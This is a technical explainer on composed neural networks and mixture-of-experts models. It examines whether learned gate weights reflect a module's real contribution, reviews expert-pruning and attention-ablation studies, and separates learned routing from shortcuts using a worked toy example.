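# Unequal weighting of modules that nobody specified: telling learned routing from a shortcut in composed networks

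## Composed networks and weightings that nobody specified

A composed network is a neural network that combines the outputs of several modules into one answer. Engineers build such networks to reuse existing models, to handle sound and pictures together, or to enlarge a language model without increasing the computation each step requires. When a composed network is trained only on final answers, it often comes to weight one module more heavily than another, although nobody specified that it should. The network may be selecting the module that has the right information, or some accident of the data or training may have produced the same weighting.

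A module is a part of a network with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an identifiable output that other parts use. It can be as small as one layer or as large as a complete language model. A module's message is the vector it passes on for a given input. The output module takes the messages of the upstream modules as input and produces the answer. A gate is a number that multiplies a message before the network combines it with the others. A router computes the gates or picks the modules for each input.

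The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of active modules (routing) and the combination of their outputs (aggregation) as separate design decisions. Designers can fix either one by hand or leave it to training. A network with no router can therefore still end up weighting its modules unequally when it combines their outputs.

### The standard combination

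Most of the systems below use some version of one formula:

y = Σ_i g_i(x) · E_i(x)

Here x is the input, E_i(x) is the message of module i, and g_i(x) is that module's gate. The sign Σ_i means that the network adds up the products over all modules, and y is the vector that it passes on. In the usual design, the router multiplies x by a trained matrix W_r to get one score per module, h(x) = W_r · x. A function called softmax turns the scores into gates:

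g_i(x) = exp(h_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

The gates are then all positive and sum to 1. With two modules and scores of 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the gates are about 0.8 and 0.2. Because the sum is fixed, one gate can rise only if another falls, so a module's gate may be low mainly because another module's score is high.

Large networks usually keep only the few modules with the highest scores, but they differ in when they apply the softmax. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives as standard a version that applies the softmax to all modules before selecting, so the remaining gates can sum to less than 1. Other networks select first and apply the softmax only to the selected modules. If the two selected modules have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 among all modules, the same router scores produce gates of 0.4 and 0.1 when the softmax comes first, and 0.8 and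 0.2 when selection comes first.

### Three kinds of composed network

One way to compose models is to join finished ones with a few trained layers. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models), which connects two of Google's language models and keeps both frozen, so training doesn't change their parameters. A small "augmenting" model has a special skill, and a larger "anchor" model writes the answer. At regular intervals in the augmenting model, a trained linear map converts its vectors to the anchor's size. A trained cross-attention layer then takes the anchor's current vector as a query, compares it with the converted vectors at each position in the text, and returns a weighted average of them. CALM adds this average to the anchor's vector.

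Bansal and colleagues built one test that needs both models. The augmenting model had memorised 25,000 pairs of short strings and numbers, and the anchor could do arithmetic. On sums written with the strings in place of the numbers, the augmenting model alone got 0.7% right and the anchor alone 0%. The composed network got 84.3%, although the examples used to train the connecting layers covered only a fifth of the strings. In a separate translation test, composition with a specialised model improved on the anchor in 175 of 192 languages. When an untrained model replaced the specialised one, with the same number of added parameters, only 43 languages improved, so the gain came mostly from the specialised model and not from the extra layers.

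No single number in CALM gives the augmenting model's share. The attention weights sum to 1 over positions in the text, not over the two models, and the anchor's own vector always enters at full strength. A more recent design has an explicit gate. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, couple two frozen language models by replacing the receiving model's state h with

(1 − σ) · h + σ · f(s)

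where s is the sending model's state, f is a trained translation network, and σ is a gate between 0 and 1. At 0 the receiver carries on as if it were alone; at 1 the translated message replaces its state entirely. The gate depends on the receiver's state and not on the incoming message, which limits what it can respond to at any one step.

Another kind of composed network uses parallel encoders, modules that each turn raw input into a vector. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained one encoder on the sound of video clips and another on the images, joined the two vectors end to end, and used a single linear layer to classify the event in the clip. Several encoders can also process the same image. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025)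 studied such systems, including Cambrian-1, in which four vision encoders feed one language model.

In a mixture of experts, the modules are parallel blocks, called experts, inside each layer of one large network, and they usually train together from the start. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical case. The larger model has 36 layers of 128 experts each. In each layer, a linear router scores the experts for every token (a word or piece of a word), and only the four with the highest scores run. A softmax over those four scores gives the gates, which weight the experts' outputs before they are summed. Only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. The output module is whatever part of the network takes this sum as input.

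### Weighting without a gate

The audio-visual network of Peng and colleagues has no gate anywhere, and it still weights its modules. Its last layer multiplies the joined messages by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Some columns of W meet only the audio message and the rest meet only the visual one, so the same output can be written as a sum of two parts:

f(x) = W_a · φ_a + W_v · φ_v + b

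Here φ_a and φ_v are the audio and visual messages, and W_a and W_v are the two blocks of columns. Suppose each message is a single number and, for the class "dog barking", the entry in W_a is 4 and the entry in W_v is 1. If both messages equal 1, the audio encoder supplies four fifths of the score, excluding the constant. Training determined those entries in the same way as every other parameter, and the network contains no router.

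The constant b belongs to neither modality. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion*, use the same split to isolate what each modality adds, and like Peng and colleagues they assign half of b to each. This equal division is a convention, and a different one would give somewhat different shares.

### What "without supervision" means

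*Dead Weights, Live Signals* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a nearly pure case of unequal weighting that nobody specified. Its network is a graph of five frozen language models. Three small ones feed two larger ones, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, and a small trained attention layer reads the larger two and picks one of four answers to a multiple-choice question. The paper reports that this layer came to favour Phi-3-mini "without supervision".

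"Without supervision" means here that the training data had labels for the final answers but none for the weights. Each question came with its correct answer, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that answer. To supervise the weights, someone would have had to mark which of the two models the network should rely on for each question, and add a loss term that penalised a low gate on that model.

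The answer labels still shape the weights indirectly. Take two modules A and B with gates g and 1 − g. The loss L changes with g at the rate

dL/dg = (∂L/∂y) · (E_A − E_B)

where ∂L/∂y is the direction in which a change of the combined vector y raises the loss. If a small step from B's message towards A's would lower the loss on an example, training pushes g up on that example. The expression has no term for why the step helps. A's message may hold the information that the question calls for, or it may merely be easier for the half-trained output module to read at that moment.

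Authors use similar phrases more loosely. Flamant and colleagues describe their gate as learned "from task loss alone". This is true of the gate, but their loss also covers the text that the second model writes, including its calls to a calculator. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) calls its routing unsupervised because the class labels enter only the classification loss, but its training objective also steers each input to a single module and encourages balanced use of all the modules.

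### Penalties and fixed rules

That last case is a borderline one, and borderline cases are the norm in mixtures of experts. Left alone, routers usually send most tokens, and with them most of the training signal, to a small subset of the experts, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes. The common remedy is a load-balancing loss. In the form that *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives, it is

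L_aux = n · Σ_i f_i · P_i

for n experts, where f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. Training adds this term to the main loss, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. The term equals 1 when use is perfectly even and n when one expert takes everything. For two experts at 80% and 20% it is 1.36.

The balancing term keeps the same value if two experts swap places, so it penalizes an uneven average weighting without affecting which expert gets more. An 80/20 split that persists despite this penalty is in one respect more interesting than the same split without it, because the main loss must have pushed against the penalty, unless the penalty was too weak to matter.

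In practice the balancing loss affects more than the average use of each expert. Its effect depends heavily on the batch over which it counts tokens. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) points out that the tokens of a very small batch often come from one subject, so requiring even use within the batch forces every subject to spread over all the experts. Counting over the whole training batch allows an expert to specialise. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the loss with a method that adjusts a bias on each expert's score instead of adding a loss term. Under the balancing loss, the rows of the router's matrix, one per expert, became nearly three times more similar to each other. Similar rows give similar scores to the same token, so the penalty also reduces the router's ability to distinguish between experts.

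A sparsity penalty pushes the gates to concentrate weight on fewer modules. *MoRE* (2026), a network that reconstructs medical scans, includes a penalty proportional to the entropy of the gates, −Σ_i g_i log g_i. For two modules, the entropy is 0.69 at an even split, 0.50 at 80/20 and 0 when one module takes all the weight. This penalty, too, is the same whichever module gets more weight. But because it is lower for lopsided gates, a gate of 0.95 trained under it is weak evidence that the task required such an extreme weighting.

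A fixed rule, by contrast, can specify which module to use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large language model, uses hash routing in its first few layers, where a predefined function of each token's identity number determines which experts process it. Training does not affect this selection, so if one expert runs more often than another, the cause is the function and how common the tokens are. A rule can also fix only part of the weighting. Armstrong and colleagues average the messages of their three small models with a fixed weight of one third each, but each message first passes through a trained matrix, so training could still make one message larger than the others.

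### An 80/20 split

Suppose an output module reads two upstream modules, and no label, penalty or rule applies to its weights. After training, it puts 80% of its weight on module A and 20% on module B, averaged over a test set. This split does not yet support any of the conclusions below, though a reader might draw them. *Variational Encoder–Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-functional-design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (2026), for example, describes two softmax weights of this kind as reflecting the "relative importance" of audio and video for each clip.

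- A supplies 80% of what reaches the answer. This would hold if the two messages were equally large and the output module read both equally strongly, and nothing in the gates guarantees either.
- A is the better module. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Phi-3-mini alone scored 43% and Mistral-7B alone 66%, yet Armstrong and colleagues found the output module favouring Phi-3-mini there. (They inferred this from the size of the training gradients, which ran five to ten times larger on Phi-3-mini's side at the end of training. That is an indirect measure, because such gradients also grow with the size of the vectors involved.)
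- The network needs A and could do without B. If B carries the same information, the network might lose little without A. And B's 20% might decide precisely the questions on which A is wrong.
- A would win again. A second run from different starting values might favour B. Armstrong and colleagues report one run per benchmark.
- The network turns to A when A has the right information. An average of 80% fits a gate that stands at 0.8 on every input, which is a fixed preference. It fits equally well a gate that stands at 1 on four inputs in five and at 0 on the fifth. Even a gate that moves in this way may be following the variable that determines which module is informed (learned routing), or some accidental feature that happened to accompany that variable in the training data (a shortcut).

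## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

An 80/20 split between two gates can be a poor guide to each module's contribution or importance, one of which is usually what readers want to know. The gates are only intermediate values in the calculation. A module's contribution is the part of the output module's input that comes from it, which depends on the gate, the size of the module's message and the readout (the weights the output module applies to the combined vector). A module's importance is how much worse the answers become without it.

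### Gates are not identified

Take a module with message E and gate g. Multiply the message by any positive number c and divide the gate by c:

(g / c) · (c · E) = g · E

If a module ends in a linear layer, multiplying that layer's parameters by a nonzero constant c multiplies the module's message by c. Dividing the weight g by c then leaves the product of weight and message unchanged, so every later layer receives the same vector and the network gives the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity like g unidentified because different values fit the data equally well.

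Even though softmax gates must sum to 1, two networks that agree on every input can split the weight between modules in opposite ways. Suppose module A has a fixed gate of 0.8 and module B has a fixed gate of 0.2. If A's message is multiplied by 4 and B's is divided by 4, gates of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B give the same combined vector as before. If the softmax gates vary from input to input, the same rescaling keeps the direction of the combined vector and changes only its length, and a next layer that normalises length removes that difference.

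How a gate changes across inputs is better evidence of a module's contribution than the gate's level. Suppose a gate that does not compete with others is 0.8 on some inputs and 0.2 on the rest. Dividing the gate by a constant changes both values but not the fourfold ratio between them. However, a module can also make its own messages longer on some inputs than on others.

### From the gate to the score

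Message lengths can differ without anyone rescaling them. Suppose module A has a gate of 0.8 and a message of length 1, while module B has a gate of 0.2 and a message of length 10. After gating, the lengths are 0.8 and 2.0. If the output module is equally sensitive to both messages, B contributes two and a half times as much as A, even though its gate is a quarter the size.

It may not. An output module usually scores an answer by multiplying the combined vector by a readout vector w, and module i's part of that score is

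g_i · |E_i| · |w| · cos θ_i

where the bars stand for length and θ_i is the angle between the message and w. Let w have length 1 and let A's message point exactly along it. B's part then depends on its direction:

| Angle between B's message and the readout | A's part | B's part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 60° | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 90° | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 120° | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

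At 90° the longer message has no effect on this answer's score, and at 120° it outweighs A and makes the score negative. Even a large part of the score can be unimportant. If B added 2.0 to every possible answer's score on every input, removing B would never change which answer wins.

Researchers have proposed corrections for most of these gaps. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) recommends measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. *REAP the Experts* (2025) does the same for mixtures of experts, and notes that ranking experts by how often they run treats all active experts as contributing equally. *TENP* (2026) adds a term for how much an expert changes the direction of its input vector, which the product of gate weight and output length doesn't capture.

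Accounting for message length can matter a good deal in practice. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed half of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. The full model averaged 67.2 on eight benchmarks. Keeping the experts with the largest total gates gave an average of 56.5, while keeping those with the highest scores, based on gate times message length, gave 66.6. With only 64 experts left in each layer, the averages were 8.8 using total gates and 45.2 using the score. The score also gave more weight to tokens whose vectors the experts changed most, so message length does not account for all of the improvement.

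Researchers still infer a module's contribution directly from its gate. In *Cross-Architectural Mixture-of-Experts with Adaptive Soft Routing for Plant Leaf Disease Classification*, Hoang and Phan (2026) combined three image encoders and found average gates of about 0.58, 0.29 and 0.14. They describe the first as making the "strongest overall contribution". Their network normalises the encoders' features before gating, which removes much of the freedom to rescale them and makes this inference safer, but it still doesn't account for the readout. The averages also hide large variation across inputs, since the encoder that averaged 0.14 overall had a gate of 0.66 on healthy leaves.

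*PQFA* (2026), which classifies pairs of texts and images, warns against treating its gate values as causal attributions. The gates give more weight to the image-side vector, but that vector also carries information from the text, because the text and image encoders exchange information through cross-attention before the gates are applied.

### Why training does not close the gap

There is a natural argument that training should bring gates and importance together anyway:

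1. Training changes the parameters of the network so as to reduce the error of its answers.
2. The gates are parameters, or the network computes them from parameters, so training sets them too.
3. Error is lower when the more important module has the larger gate.
4. So, after training, the more important module has the larger gate.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of the networks discussed here, but premise 3 is not. The two networks with opposite splits have the same error on every input, so low error does not require one split rather than the other. Error depends on the gate, the message and the readout together, and a small gate does not increase the error if a long message or a strong readout compensates for it.

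The derivative that moves a gate during training does not measure a module's importance either. It reflects the effect of a very small change in the gate, whereas importance depends on the effect of removing the module's whole message. Near the end of training, the derivative is close to zero for both indispensable and useless modules, because changing either gate slightly would not help.

A weaker premise is plausible. Training usually starts with nearly equal gates and messages of similar size, and it may tend to raise the gates of useful modules even though nothing forces it to. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

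### Seven features and nine seeds

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. They simulated EEG recordings (electrical activity at the scalp) with a standard model of a small patch of brain tissue, and trained a network to infer four of the model's physiological parameters from each recording. The network received seven summary features of the signal, measured at five electrodes. A small gating network read all seven and computed one gate for each, which multiplied the feature before it reached the main network. The features are simpler than the messages of trained modules, but the gates work in the same way. One version used sigmoid gates, each set independently between 0 and 1, and another used softmax gates.

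The researchers measured importance by removing one feature at a time, retraining from scratch, and recording the drop in R², the share of the variation in the true parameters that the network's estimates explain. They did this for nine random seeds, each with its own training data. They also ranked features by the average of gate times absolute feature value, which accounts for the size of the feature values as well as the gates.

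| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Rank by removal | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Total signal power mattered about five times as much as any other feature, yet it ranked last by sigmoid gate value and second to last by softmax gate value. The rank correlation between how much features mattered and their gate values, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates, and was negative for all nine seeds. Leaving out total signal power weakened the correlation to −0.41 for both gates, so that feature alone does not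 explain the result.

With the raw gates alone, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.21. Accounting for size made the disagreement worse here, although it should bring a gate closer to a contribution. The weaker, raw-gate correlations are probably the fairer ones to quote against reading gates directly, and they are still negative.

There are two reasons to be cautious about generalising. The 90 training runs are enough for the removal experiments in only one of the three configurations (no gate, sigmoid, softmax), so at least one of the two gates is compared with a benchmark from a network built differently. Retraining also lets the remaining features compensate for the one removed. Dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope all describe how fast the signal varies, so a network could use each of them heavily and still lose little when one is removed.

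That would explain high gates on unimportant features, but not the low gate on total signal power. Rescaling might explain the low gate, since the main network can compensate for a shrunken feature with larger weights. Alternatively, the gates themselves may carry information. The gating network receives signal power as an input, so it can vary the other six gates with it, and the main network can recover something about signal power from the result. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that jointly trained selectors can encode predictions this way, but they say their study does not establish what the gate tracked.

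### Removing experts from language models

Large mixtures of experts allow a different test, in which researchers remove an expert from a trained model and measure the damage on a single token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ran this test on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They examined four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete: how often an expert runs, the average size of its output, its average gate when active, and how much its output varies. They used five layers in each model, giving 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

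For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, removed the highest-ranked one and recorded the change in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more. They reported the difference as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

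None of the 60 combinations passed their test, which required a result to meet a corrected significance threshold and be confirmed by a second, rank-based test. All effects were below 0.23, and their signs varied from layer to layer. With 200 positions, the margins of error were about ±0.14, so the test could have missed small real effects. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect.

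They report one exception, which used the gate on the token in question rather than a usage statistic. Ranking experts by that gate predicted damage at OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231). After correction, it did not predict damage at OLMoE's other layers or at any tested layer of the other two models.

This exception looks less secure than the paper suggests. Its rank-based test gave p = 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. One of the 60 combinations, the variability of expert outputs at Qwen's last layer, had an almost identical effect of 0.222 and also passed the first test. The paper dismisses that result as noise because its rank-based test gave p = 0.036. A reader could reasonably accept both results as weak signals or reject both, but treating them differently seems harder to justify.

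A second experiment shows why the rankings predicted so little. At one OLMoE layer at a time, the researchers removed the active experts with the largest gates, from one up to seven of the eight. In the six layers they tested, the average rise in loss after seven removals was as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

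A rise of 0.083 nats means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 8%, and a rise of 0.431 means it falls by about 35%. At an earlier layer, the model can therefore lose almost everything the selected experts add with little harm. No ranking can predict the damage well when there is hardly any. Even at the last layer, the harm is concentrated in a small share of positions. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, but the rise exceeded 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions.

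The researchers also examined where the link between gate and effect fails. In both OLMoE and Qwen, experts with larger gates changed the layer's output more. This is partly true by construction, because the change is measured as the length of the expert's message after it is multiplied by the gate. In the Qwen layers tested from layer 6 onwards, larger changes in the layer's output went with larger effects on the final scores, but in OLMoE this link became strong only at the last layer.

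Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, support the earlier half of that chain. They split the effect of deleting expert j on a layer's output into two parts:

change in output = g_j · E_j + rerouting

The rerouting term covers the replacement expert that the router now picks and the new gates of the experts that remain. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute, so the researchers compared the exact ranking of experts with one that ignores rerouting and uses only gate times message length. The two rankings usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete, and never on less than roughly 85%. Gate times message length is therefore a good guide to what a layer loses when an expert is deleted, but not necessarily to what the final answer loses.

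The method of choosing experts matters greatly when pruning removes them from every layer at once, which is far more drastic than removing a few at one layer for one token. When Dong and colleagues kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, a random choice averaged 17.4, a choice by frequency 31.6 and a choice by total gate value 56.5. These results are a counterexample to Engmann and colleagues' further conclusion that existing pruning methods succeed because redundancy makes most ways of choosing experts interchangeable.

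### Evidence that weights can be informative

The figures from DeepSeek-R1 also support using gates to choose experts, since choosing by gate did far better than choosing at random. Dong and colleagues then removed the experts that ranked in the top half by gate in one domain but in no other. Removing the mathematics experts lowered the score on a mathematics test by 9.8 points, removing the coding experts lowered the score on a coding test by 6.6, and removing the science experts lowered the score on a science test by 11.8. Scores in the other domains rose or fell by at most 2.3 points. Gates added up over many tokens and all layers did identify experts that the model needed for a kind of task.

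Other pruning results are partly consistent with this. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that an expert's frequency of use and average router score were effective priors for its importance across several models. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping gate information to preserve a particular skill and dropping it to preserve general ability, because rankings that include gates depend more on the text used to compute them.

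Gate and message size may also rise together. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* found that higher router scores went with stronger internal responses from the chosen expert in all three models it examined. If the same holds for final messages, cases like the one above, where a gate of 0.2 multiplies a message ten times as long, should be uncommon in such models.

Some networks also have weights designed to select inputs. Deshmukh and colleagues cite TabNet, a 2021 network for tabular data that learns sparse masks over its input columns. The masks identified the relevant columns in synthetic data, where those columns were known, but on a real census dataset, learned masks and attention scores agreed poorly with a standard method for attributing predictions to inputs. A mask fixed at exactly zero for a column does rule out a contribution from that column, however, because no later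 layer can scale zero back up.

### The debate about attention

Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute in 2019. Many text classifiers at the time computed a vector for each word and then averaged the vectors using attention weights that summed to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights to explain which words had produced the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the gradient measure was about 0.37 for a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the sentence, and about 0.65 for an encoder that treated each word separately. They attributed the difference to the recurrent encoder mixing words together in each vector, so that the weight on one position applies to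 several words. They also searched for very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and often found them.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the search for alternative weights. They argued that changing the weights by hand for each example separates the weights from the network that computes them, and that the existence of another possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also added two useful tests.

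One study fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On a news classification task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The study set that dataset aside because attention that a model does not need is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. This objection applies fairly strongly to the EEG study, where the network scored an R² of 0.791 without gates and 0.792 with sigmoid gates. Those gates may have been free to drift because the network's performance barely depended on them, and gates that improve accuracy might track importance better.

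In the other test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler model that read each word in isolation. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. The trained weights therefore held information about which words were useful. But they also trained whole networks that gave similar predictions with quite different attention, and they cautioned against expecting one true interpretation from the weights.

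Later papers did not settle the argument. Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. Naim and Asher (2024) argued in *On explaining with attention matrices* that the formal case against attention weights was mistaken, but even their defence relies on a processed version of the weights, a component they isolate from the attention matrix and argue has a causal role.

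### Attention shares in a robot model

*EWAM* (2026), from the company Yinwang Intelligent Technology, describes a recent system whose developers kept attention and use apart. EWAM controls robots with three modules that run side by side through 30 layers. One processes the instruction and the current image, one predicts future video, and one produces the robot's movements. In every layer, the action module can attend to all three. Nobody specified how it should divide its attention, and the division changed markedly with depth:

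| Layers | Vision-language | Video | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 75.4% | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| 10–19 | 36.6% | 24.3% | 39.1% |
| 20–29 | 25.2% | 15.3% | 59.5% |

The developers state that these shares show where information is routed, not whether it affects behaviour. That limit holds even though the pattern appeared across 50 simulated tasks and fits an appealing story in which the system first understands the task, then imagines the outcome, then acts. To test for an effect on behaviour, the developers blocked the action module's access to video in one group of layers at a time and measured how often the robot completed its task.

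With full access to video, the model succeeded 92.8% of the time. Blocking video in the first ten layers lowered success by 0.8 percentage points. Blocking it in the last ten lowered success by 27.0 points, more than 30 times as much, although video's share of attention was almost the same in both groups (14.1% and 15.3%). In the middle ten layers, video received 24.3% of the attention, less than either of the other two sources, yet blocking it there reduced success to 0.25%.

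Part of that collapse may come from putting a finished network into a state that never occurred in training, which is a general problem with removal experiments. In a separate comparison, the developers trained models without robot pretraining. The full design succeeded 83% of the time, and a model that never had access to video in the middle layers succeeded 78% of the time. A source can thus be nearly indispensable to a network trained with it, even though a network trained without it performs only modestly worse.

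## Learned routing and the shortcuts that look like it

Learned routing and a shortcut can produce almost the same weights on the training data, so even an exact measure of each module's contribution would not show why the weights have those values. The difference is in how the weights would respond if conditions changed.

The difference is easy to calculate in an invented network that answers yes-or-no questions about short video clips. Module A processes the picture, module B processes the sound, and each produces an answer. A router then picks one answer, so one gate is always 1 and the other 0. In every clip, noise has replaced either the picture or the sound. The module with the intact track is always right, while the other guesses at random and is right half the time. The picture is intact in 80% of clips. Each file also has a tag that names the intact track, and the tag is correct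 in 95% of clips, whichever track is intact. Yes and no are equally common as correct answers whether the picture or the sound is intact.

### A counterfactual definition

Let z be the variable that determines which module has the right information. In the clips, z is the identity of the intact track. Let u be everything else about the input, such as the question, the subject of the clip and the tag. The network has learned routing if its weights meet two conditions:

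- When z changes and u stays the same, the weight moves to the module that now has the information.
- When u changes and z stays the same, the weights stay the same.

To check this on a clip with an intact picture, an experimenter would restore the sound, replace the picture with noise and leave the tag alone. The weight should move from A to B. The experimenter would then edit only the tag on the original clip, and the weight should stay on A.

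Both conditions are necessary, since a gate that never moves satisfies the condition about u, and a gate that follows both z and the tag may satisfy the condition about z. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) provides a formal basis for the condition about u. It formalizes the practice of altering an input to "see what happens" as a requirement that a model's output would have been the same if a given feature had been different. Nobody can alter every feature of a clip in every combination, but according to *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), a model that is invariant to each of several single changes is also invariant to their combinations, so the combinations don't need separate tests.

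Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of this sort on large language models in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They compared the experts the router chose for the same word used in the same sense and in different senses. In another experiment, they kept the sentence fixed and replaced one word with another of similar or dissimilar meaning. They found that meaning affects the choice of experts. This does not yet establish learned routing in the sense above, because the comparisons do not show that the newly chosen experts were better for the new meaning.

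### Shortcuts

The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules into nested groups. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. Fewer still, including the solution the designers intended, keep working when the data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution but fails when the data differ in this way.

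Their toy example uses images of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the other two corners. A small network classified new images of the same kind well, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so test images of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network used.

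In a composed network, a shortcut can affect the weights, the messages or both. Four kinds matter here:

- A fixed preference favours one module whatever the input.
- A proxy-following router responds to a cue that usually accompanies z, such as the tag.
- An answer-coding choice conveys the answer by which module the router picks, so the content of the message adds nothing.
- An answer-carrying message contains the finished answer in place of the information that the module was meant to supply.

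### Three rules for the same clips

The accuracy of a fixed preference for A, of following the tag and of learned routing can be worked out directly. A rule is always right when it picks the informed module, and right half the time when it picks the other:

always A: 0.80 · 1 + 0.20 · 0.5 = 0.90

follow the tag: 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.975

learned routing: 1.00

The average weight on A is 1.00 for the fixed preference and 0.80 for learned routing. A router that follows the tag picks A in 95% of the clips with an intact picture and in 5% of the others, so its average weight on A is 0.80 · 0.95 + 0.20 · 0.05 = 0.77.

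In half of all clips, the guessing module agrees with the informed one by chance. Every rule is right on those clips, so they provide no evidence about the router. Where the modules disagree, a rule is right exactly when it picks the informed module, and accuracy falls to 0.80 for the fixed preference and 0.95 for the tag. On the clips where the modules disagree and the tag is wrong, a router that follows the tag always fails, but the fixed preference still scores 0.80 because the tag's errors are equally common for both tracks.

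| | Always A | Follow the tag | Learned routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight on A | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, all clips | 0.90 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, modules disagree | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, modules disagree and tag is wrong | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average weights of 0.77 and 0.80 would hardly help distinguish tag-following from learned routing. They also wouldn't reliably reveal a fixed preference, since a gate held at 0.8 on every clip would have the same average as learned routing.

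Overall accuracy is not much more useful. The clips where the modules disagree and the tag is wrong make up 5% · 0.5 = 2.5% of the total, or 25 in a test set of 1,000, and they account for the whole gap between 0.975 and 1.00. In a real network the best achievable accuracy is usually unknown, and a few mislabelled answers could hide a gap this small. On those 25 clips alone, a network using the shortcut has an accuracy of 0, and one that has learned routing has an accuracy of 1.

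Researchers have to choose such conflict cases to suit the shortcut they suspect. Clips with wrong tags expose tag-following completely but hardly expose a fixed preference for A. That preference shows up on clips where the sound is intact and the modules disagree, because it always fails there. Changing the whole test distribution also separates the two rules. If the picture is intact in only 20% of clips, always choosing A gives an accuracy of 0.20 + 0.80 · 0.5 = 0.60, while following the tag still gives 0.975. If the tag is right only half the time, following it gives 0.75, while always choosing A still gives 0.90.

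Following the tag improves accuracy over a fixed preference only if the tag is right more often than A is informed. A tag with reliability r gives an accuracy of (1 + r) / 2, which exceeds the fixed preference's 0.90 only when r is above 0.80. Training on final answers therefore favours following the tag in this example, but would favour a fixed preference if the tag were right 75% of the time.

### A proxy in working routers

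Some routers choose between whole language models, usually to save money by sending easy queries to a cheaper one. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers that predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a query. The routers were trained on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge the answers of competing models, and 120,000 synthetic examples.

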